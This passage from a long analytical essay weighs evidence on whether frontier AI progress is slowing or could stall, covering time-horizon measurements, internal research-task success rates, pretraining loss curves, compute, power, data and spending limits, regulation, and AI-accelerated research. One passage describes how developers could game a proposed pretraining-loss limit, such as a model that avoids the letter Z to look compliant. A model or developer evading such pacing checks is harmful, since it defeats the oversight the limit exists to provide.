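A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the relationship curve to fit the data, and estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it.

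Difficulty barely rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, but the straight line was about right elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The revised version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method did on all 12 scores tried. Most of the improvement in prediction came from GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes.

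This is not evidence of a slowdown. The easy stretch came early, and the leading models had passed it by 2025, so the later doublings were harder. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability directly, without converting it into human time, and the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. They say they do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that tasks longer than a day could contain another easy stretch or a hard one, which METR's straight-line formula would not reveal.

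Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*. He argues that AI has no scale on which each extra point always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer, and that without one nobody can settle whether AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. He is right about ability in general, but a forecaster can still ask narrower questions, such as whether the horizon on a given set of tasks now takes longer to double than it used to. That question has a clear enough answer, though it does not show how much more useful a model with twice the horizon is.

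### Success on real research work

The strongest evidence against a slowdown comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents, models that carry out a task step by step on a computer, finish its researchers' tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

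Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these data, and similar figures from Google, with the horizons implied by benchmarks. METR has not measured every model, so he estimated the missing horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. When he compared the same models at 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, he put the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which was therefore about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

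Some gap was to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work and when people judge the result as a whole. Its measurements of how long tasks take humans also come from contractors new to the project, who need longer than someone who already works on it.

Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. This has some merit, because 26.7 hours looks high for an 80 per cent horizon. METR's 50 per cent horizon for GPT-6 Astra seems to be about 40 hours, and Opus 4.6's 80 per cent horizon was roughly a tenth of its 50 per cent horizon, or perhaps a fifth on the fits most favourable to it. Similar ratios would give Astra an 80 per cent horizon of 4 to 8 hours and shrink the 133-fold gap to between 20-fold and 40-fold, which is still very large.

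The next objection is that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies would not describe the frontier. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable figures. The closest substitute is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR saw internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises its main finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR describes much of the evidence as open to several interpretations. Still, the whole range is above one, which would mean that progress has accelerated.

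The last objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible, because researchers try things that turn out not to work. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. If a fifth were impossible, it could not reliably exceed 80 per cent at any task length. Most of the tasks in METR's set, by contrast, have been completed by at least one person.

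OpenAI's own percentages allow a rough check on growth. Putting METR's curve through the two bands for each month, with each band placed at its geometric middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives these horizons:

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80 per cent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

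Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, 16 minutes is close to the 12 that follow from Naam's ratio. The table suggests that he is right about reliability, but that his conclusion does not apply to the 50 per cent horizon, which METR's critics and supporters mostly argue about. The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the original seven.

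The two horizons can diverge if agents are getting much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones for reasons largely unrelated to length, such as vague instructions, missing context or an unworkable idea. The mix of tasks also changes over time. OpenAI's earlier report of September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex work. If tasks with the same estimated length have become harder, the success rates understate how much the agents have improved.

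### Which measures show slowing

Epoch AI, whose index Naam used, has also tested six leading models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two at the top of the index. This is further evidence that benchmark scores overstate usefulness, but like METR's judgment tasks, the test was done only once, so it doesn't show how fast models are improving.

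| Measure | Period | What happened to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50 per cent horizon | 2019 to 2026 | Faster: doubling time fell from about 7 months to 3.6 |
| Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability | To May 2026 | Steady, almost identical to METR's trend |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Since October 2025 | Faster, by 1.3 to 3 times |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50 per cent success | March to October 2026 | Doubling about every 5 months, with no earlier figure to compare |
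| OpenAI's research tasks, 80 per cent success | March to October 2026 | Slow growth, with no earlier figure to compare |
| Judgment tasks at METR, staff work at Epoch AI | November 2026 | Low scores, trend unknown |

Only the 80 per cent horizon on real research work appears to be growing slowly, and seven months of data can't show whether it ever grew faster. Every measure with a record long enough to reveal a slowdown shows steady or faster growth. AI was therefore still improving in November 2026, at least on tasks whose results a computer can check, and forecasters can reasonably treat this as a continuing trend that may stop. They have much less reason to assume that AI is improving at the same rate on work that needs judgment or high reliability.

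## What could stop progress at the AI frontier

Technical limits, withdrawn money and government restrictions stopped most of the technologies described so far. Each could affect AI only through its inputs or the money that pays for them. Unlike rockets and reactors, AI models now do part of the research that produces better models, which works against a stall.

### The Stanford panel and the loss curves

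*Scaling* means building AI models with ever more compute and data. Every five years, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field. The third panel, which reported on 10 November 2026, credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thought it was running into data and compute constraints (Smith 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin 2026) explains that developers are short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much.

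The panel expected developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. It did not predict a stall, and thought the next five years could be as surprising as the last five. It also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how well the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, had learned to predict text. Laboratories usually keep these figures secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) accepts that publishing them helps competitors but thinks the need for shared safety measures matters more.

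The measure is the *pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Over n such predictions, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

So e^(−L) is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the values OpenAI published, which convert as follows.

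| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right fragment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a laboratory's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in under six months.

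The slower of the chart's two lines suggests that pretraining did plateau for a time, although Raschka takes the chart as confirmation that it never did. That line implies a total fall of less than 0.1 between 2022 and early 2026, of which the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 accounts for 0.08. On this measure, OpenAI's base models seem to have improved very little for nearly three years after GPT-4. People who said in 2024 that pretraining had hit a wall were probably describing a real slowdown, but it turned out to be temporary.

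AI kept improving through those years because developers had found another way to use compute. They taught models to reason through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o has a capability score of 127, and the reasoning model o3 has a score of 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

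Progress may also slow when developers can no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. A developer that uses 1 per cent of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by giving it half the total, without buying more. After that, it can grow only as fast as total compute does. A forum post about METR's January 2026 results, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted for this reason that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November measurements showed no sign of that yet.

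Anthropic's chief science officer posted the company's own loss curve on 4 December. Like OpenAI's, the curve falls over time. It ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the November model as clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

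There are two reasons to be careful with these curves. OpenAI measured its loss on code from its own codebase, so a model trained on more code would score better without being any better at history or law. Text is also never perfectly predictable, so the loss must level off somewhere above zero, and nobody knows where. But if a shortage of data or compute were already limiting pretraining, the loss should have fallen more slowly in 2026, and it fell much faster.

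### How much room is left for compute, chips and power

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, according to 机器之心, which quotes the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, a far weaker model released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so those Claude models used less than five times as much compute.

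This fits the AI100 panel's view that larger runs cost too much, since a developer with cheap compute would presumably use more of it. It also means that the physical limits are a long way off. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by the end of the decade:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in operations | Multiple of 10²⁶ |
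|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2,000 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ | 9,000 |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 20,000 |
| Delays in passing signals between chips | 3 × 10³¹ | 300,000 |

These are central estimates with very wide ranges. A developer that started at 10²⁶ in 2026 and quadrupled the size of its runs every year would reach the power limit in about five and a half years.

Power comes first because larger training runs would need so much of it. A typical AI chip of 2024 was rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, reached perhaps 40 per cent of that in training, and drew about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Doing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes some 29,000 such chips and 40 megawatts, as much as a large factory uses. Doing 2 × 10²⁹ with the same chips in the same time would take about 80 gigawatts, roughly a sixth of US electricity use. The Epoch estimate is feasible only if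 chips become much more efficient and runs last longer, as Epoch assumed.

A war or blockade around Taiwan could stop most of the world's supply of leading AI chips at once. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, though it opened an American factory in 2025, according to besthub.dev's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of a Stanford report. Many measures of technological progress stopped improving during the Depression and the Second World War, so a shock of this kind is plausible.

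New chips also take time to arrive in quantity. In his forum comments, *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects that a system Nvidia has announced for 2027 will not be installed in bulk until 2029. Delays like this could pause growth in the size of the largest training runs for a year or two, much as a late generation of cable held up progress in optical fibre.

### Whether the text runs out

Compute and data have to grow together, but at different rates. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that a developer gets the most from a budget by using about 20 tokens of text for each of the model's weights. (A token is a fragment, on average about three-quarters of a word.) Training takes about six operations per weight per token. With N weights and D tokens, the compute C is

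C = 6ND = 120N², when D = 20N

Under this rule, the text needed for training grows only with the square root of the compute. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens. A run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations would need all of it. That is 270 times the compute of a 10²⁶ run, an increase that would take about four years if training compute grows fourfold a year.

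This calculation cannot settle the panel's complaint about a shortage of *high-quality* text, because the stock includes a lot of poor text. The AI Index, Stanford's other regular report on the field, argues that a shortage is not imminent. According to besthub.dev, it found that purely synthetic text, written by AI models, cannot yet replace human text in pretraining, but that mixing the two can speed up training five- to tenfold. Reinforcement learning needs checkable problems more than it needs text. Computers can generate such problems for mathematics and code, but it is much harder to generate them for work that requires judgment. If a data shortage does stop progress, it will probably affect some kinds of work more than others.

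### Why spending growth has to slow

No quantity can keep growing several times faster than the economy that pays for it. If spending on AI makes up a share s₀ of the economy, grows by a factor k each year, and cannot exceed a share s*, then it reaches that ceiling after

t = ln(s*/s₀) / ln(k/(1 + g)) years

where g is the growth rate of the economy. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts AI investment in the United States at about $286 billion in 2025, or 0.9 per cent of the American economy. The table assumes that the economy grows by 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. Its last column uses 17 per cent because all private investment in the country, from houses to oil wells, comes to about that.

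| Yearly growth in AI spending | Years from 2025 to reach 5% of the economy | Years from 2025 to reach 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| 2 times | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The Stanford figure leaves out most of what the big cloud companies spend on their own data centres, so the true dates are earlier. AI might also enlarge the economy enough to raise the ceiling, but the panel found that AI's effect does not yet show up in macroeconomic data. Spending can therefore double every year until about 2030 at the latest, or triple every year for a shorter time.

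If AI spending grew only as fast as the economy, progress would slow without stopping, because a fixed budget buys more computing each year. Suppose spending now doubles annually, the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for image recognition. A developer's effective compute then grows about 6.6-fold a year. After the slowdown in spending, it would grow about 3.5-fold a year, which is two-thirds of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If spending had been tripling before the slowdown, and algorithms then improved at half their old speed because researchers had fewer new chips to experiment on, progress would fall to about a third of its old rate.

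If growth in METR's time horizon slowed in proportion, its doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to between 5 and 11 months. METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was seven months. These numbers are rough, and the figure for algorithms comes from a different kind of AI, but a ceiling on spending seems more likely to return progress to its earlier pace than to cause a plateau.

### Debt, revenue and the AI winters

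Investors could also pull out well before AI reaches any ceiling, though revenue was growing quickly at the start of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold yearly rate in the first months of 2026.

By the autumn OpenAI's growth had faltered. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. If revenue had been tripling every year, it would have risen by a fifth in that time. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two months is a short period. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted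 losses widen* (November 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, so the company spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue. The AI100 panel concluded that, across the industry, "AI is not yet paying its way".

Borrowing fills part of the gap. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank of England warned in late November that debt for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. A loss of confidence in either company then hurts both.

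Several conditions that preceded the AI winters are therefore at least partly in place. Users do not yet cover the full cost. AI has more backers than the three agencies that paid for machine translation, but their finances are so entangled that they could withdraw together. Bonds must also be repaid on fixed dates, whether or not the profits have arrived. Customers may also find an older or smaller model good enough, just as people who had once needed Lisp machines found ordinary workstations good enough. That would reduce sales of the newest models but not the use of AI.

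The biggest difference is the size of the paying market. The American government spent $252 million in total on AI in 1986, and OpenAI now takes in about that much every two days. Companies in its position can cut training and live on revenue from their existing models, which a laboratory that depended on DARPA could not do.

Developers would also keep their chips if investment fell. If chip purchases have been doubling every year, the chips installed by the end of any year amount to about twice that year's purchases (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If purchases then fell by half, the stock would still grow by 25 per cent in the next year, ignoring chips that wear out. Developers could go on training models for some time after a crash, though on slowly ageing chips, and the crash would have to last several years before progress at the frontier stopped.

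### Ballots, bills and lawsuits

In early November 2026 American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin. Such votes delay building and push it elsewhere, since a company that cannot build in one county can try another state or country, and training runs do not have to be near users. Enough local refusals would make power and land more expensive, which would matter most if electricity is already the tightest limit.

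Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

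Neither proposal looks close to becoming law. President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026), and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Courts could order a halt without the president's agreement. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the case rests on California's laws against unfair business practices, and quotes the companies' own leaders on the dangers. An order against the companies would be harder to escape than a local vote because it would apply wherever they put their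 computers, but it would not bind a developer in China.

The AI100 panel found frontier development concentrated among a few American and Chinese developers. If the American companies stopped, the frontier would stand still until a Chinese developer caught up, and then move at that developer's pace. The effect of an American halt would therefore depend on the gap between the two countries. AI Impacts offers some evidence that others might not take over so easily, since countries still building nuclear reactors mostly use designs from before 1970. But it concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research, and that a finished model can be sent anywhere as software.

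A restriction could bind developers worldwide if the American and Chinese governments agreed on it, or if the few governments with power over the chip supply rationed chips. But even rationing has become less effective. If a developer can advance the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a limit on very large training runs would not restrict that developer.

The laboratories have also begun to discuss limiting themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. Pachocki suggests that developers agree on levels of pretraining loss and promise not to go below each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. According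 to Lorica, the same post also raises the worry that laboratories under a limit would have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning and could use the waiting time to find better ways to pretrain. This might create an overhang, with a jump in ability as soon as the limit lifted.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that limiting how well a model can predict text in pre-training would be good but weaker than the alternatives, partly because developers could cheat. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to respect the limit. No laboratory had adopted a binding limit by early December.

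### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on how far AI already counteracts these limits. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, with a team whose combined hours came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount. METR's estimate that the pace has doubled rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

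METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further, a finding that matters more for the question of stalls. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks and told METR that it did so to remove information that could help other developers. That motive is plausible, and METR was free to state its main conclusions, but outsiders have to take this finding on trust too.

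In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold by July.

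Naam doubts that this feeds on itself. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies. He argues, though, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips, and that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let g₀ be the rate of progress that growing compute and staff would produce alone, and let r be the further progress that each unit of progress brings about by speeding up research. Then the actual rate is

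g = g₀ / (1 − r)

If r reaches 1, progress no longer needs outside help. Read loosely, Naam's estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, which means AI would add 11 to 25 per cent to the pace. METR's figures give higher values. If AI caused 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it made progress 1.72 times as fast, and r is about 0.42. With the same share of the 1.4-fold speed-up for all developers, r is 0.24, not far above Naam's range. There isn't enough public data to tell which of these values is right.

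All these values of r are well below 1, which is what matters for the risk of a stall. While r stays below 1, AI multiplies the effect of outside resources but cannot replace them. If growth in compute and staff fell by half, the rate of progress would eventually fall by half too, though from a higher level.

The value of r could rise as models take over more of the work, but this is limited too, at least while research depends on experiments. If a laboratory spends half its time waiting for experiments to run on a fixed number of chips, even an infinitely fast AI researcher could only double the laboratory's speed. The limit disappears if models learn to choose better experiments or manage with fewer, but they were weak at this sort of judgment in METR's November tests.

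### Each cause, as it applied to AI in late 2026

| Cause of a stall | Present for AI? | Evidence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of the current method | Absent | Loss fell about seven times faster after February 2026, though it has an unknown floor | Worldwide |
| Shortage of text | Partly | The AI100 panel reports one, while the stock would allow runs some 270 times larger than 10²⁶ | Worldwide, mostly for skills a computer cannot check |
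| Shortage of power | Partly | The tightest of Epoch's limits, made worse by local opposition | Differs by country |
| Loss of chip supply | Absent, but one event could cause it | TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips | Worldwide |
| Ceiling on spending | Absent, but due by about 2030 if spending keeps doubling | Investment is already about 0.9% of the American economy | Worldwide, and a slowdown more than a stop |
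| Withdrawal of investors | Partly | OpenAI's losses and flat revenue, and the Bank of England's warning | Mostly American companies, with effects on lenders everywhere |
| Local opposition | Present | Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures | Moves the building elsewhere |
| National ban or court order | Proposed only | The bill before Congress and the San Francisco lawsuit, against a hostile White House | American developers |
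| Agreement between governments | Absent | No binding treaty limits frontier training | Worldwide, if the United States and China both kept to it |
| Limits that laboratories set themselves | Proposed only | Pachocki's plan and Anthropic's reply | Those that sign |

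## Whether existing AI capabilities could be lost

If progress at the frontier stopped, existing models would keep working. They would become unusable only if people lost every copy of the weights, or lost the chips, software, power or staff needed to run them. People could also lose the ability to train new models while still being able to run the old ones.

The weights are the hardest part to lose. NNSA had to make Fogbank again from ingredients that had changed, whereas a copied file is identical to the original. The person copying it doesn't need to understand it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard drive. If ten organisations held copies, and each independently had a 50 per cent chance of losing its own within a decade, the chance that all ten would lose theirs would be about one in a thousand.

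Some developers publish their models' weights, and thousands of people hold copies of these *open-weight* models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several tests. If every closed model vanished, benchmark scores would therefore go back by roughly a year. The setback for users might be larger, because benchmarks overstate usefulness on real work and the gap between open and closed models widened again in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

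Whether a closed model's weights survive depends mostly on one company. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses heavily in-house for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise would end if the company did, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights.

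An AI company's bankruptcy need not destroy its capabilities, because creditors can sell whatever still has value. Character.AI, which lets people chat with AI companions and was once valued at over $1 billion, went bankrupt in October 2026, as Futurism reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the service will keep running, but the buyer will not receive the accounts and data of users under 18.

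### Models that researchers can no longer test

People already lose access to models regularly, though the files survive. Keeping a model available ties up chips, and Anthropic says the cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. It has deprecated most of its models about a year after release (*Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*). On 5 January 2026 it retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through its full retirement process (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). In *Model deprecations*, the company acknowledges that researchers can't keep studying a model after it is retired, and says it hopes to make past models public again at some point.

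When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 again would have required major changes to the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. To draw a trend back to 2019, METR had to combine its old estimates for those three with its new estimates for later models.

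The scaffold can also affect how well a model performs. METR ran five models on the same tasks using its old and new software. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on the old software to 6.0 on the new, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. METR thinks the old scaffold, including its prompts, probably got slightly better performance out of both models. The other three showed no clear difference. A model restored from its weights alone might therefore do somewhat worse than it used to, and it might not be clear which missing detail was responsible. Fogbank's makers also had trouble identifying the impurity they were missing, but it is much easier to experiment on a chatbot.

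### If the supply of chips stopped

The chips that run AI models wear out, and replacing them depends on a few suppliers. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns. China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make chips and supplies more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

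AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls American self-sufficiency unrealistic and recommends keeping mineral reserves and approving second suppliers in advance. Epoch AI research, summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, found that China is more exposed than the United States to a break in the chip supply chain.

If no new chips arrived, keeping existing AI capabilities would depend on how long the installed chips lasted. A popular claim is that a busy graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, lasts three years at most. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced this to an anonymous investor's tweet quoting an anonymous Google architect, who was probably speaking in a paid interview. Goedecke also collected evidence against the claim. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full load, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's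 cloud business said it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

The failure rate of datacenter GPUs is probably between 4 and 9 per cent a year. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* bases the higher figure on Meta's records from training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips a year. Many of the affected chips can be used again, so this figure is pessimistic for new chips, though older ones may fail more often.

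The lower figure comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years until 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses data on 19,319 Titan GPUs, of which 4,220, or about 22 per cent, had one of the two main kinds of failure. That is roughly 4 per cent a year, or slightly more if some of the chips were installed late. Cooling made a big difference. Goedecke reports that even in the coolest part of each cabinet, survival after six years ranged from over 90 per cent in the lowest positions to over 60 per cent in the highest.

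Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, studied a working cluster and found that major GPU failures are largely random and hard to predict, so a constant yearly rate is a reasonable approximation. The last column of the table is about people and uses the rate at which Lockheed's workers lost their experience of building the L-1011 airliner.

| Years since the halt | Chips still working, 4% failing a year | Chips still working, 9% failing a year | Training experience left, at Lockheed's rate |
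|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 91% | 61% |
| 3 | 88% | 75% | 23% |
| 5 | 82% | 62% | 9% |
| 10 | 66% | 39% | Under 1% |

In the first year, a break in chip supply would mostly stop growth in AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts recent growth at 2.6-fold a year, so after one year companies would have a little over a third of the compute they had expected, but nearly all of what they had before. Prices would rise, and the least valuable uses of AI would stop first.

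By the third year, companies would be running every old chip that still worked. Operators normally replace working GPUs because newer ones do more with the same electricity. In Goedecke's example, a newer Nvidia chip draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work. With no newer chips on sale, operators would no longer have that reason to replace working ones.

After ten years, between a third and three-fifths of the chips would have failed, and spare power supplies and network parts might be scarce, but a lot of compute would remain. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At the pessimistic failure rate, the equivalent of about 780,000 H100s would still work a decade later. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, takes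 about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, so the working chips could do more than 25 of these runs at once.

### If training stopped

A long halt in training would do most of its damage by eroding expertise, as money and talent moved to other industries. If AI researchers lost experience at the rate Lockheed did, most of it would be gone while most of the chips still worked. A laboratory that kept its staff together would lose expertise more slowly, but some of the skill is tacit and would fade because nobody could practise it during the halt.

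One example is researchers' ability to spot an unpromising training run from its settings and the start of its loss curve, and stop it early. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models have learned to do this. They collected 682 real training runs from public records, showed each model the first 20 per cent of a run along with its settings, description and code, and asked it to predict the rest. A score of 0 means the forecast was no better than repeating the last value shown, and 1 means it was perfect.

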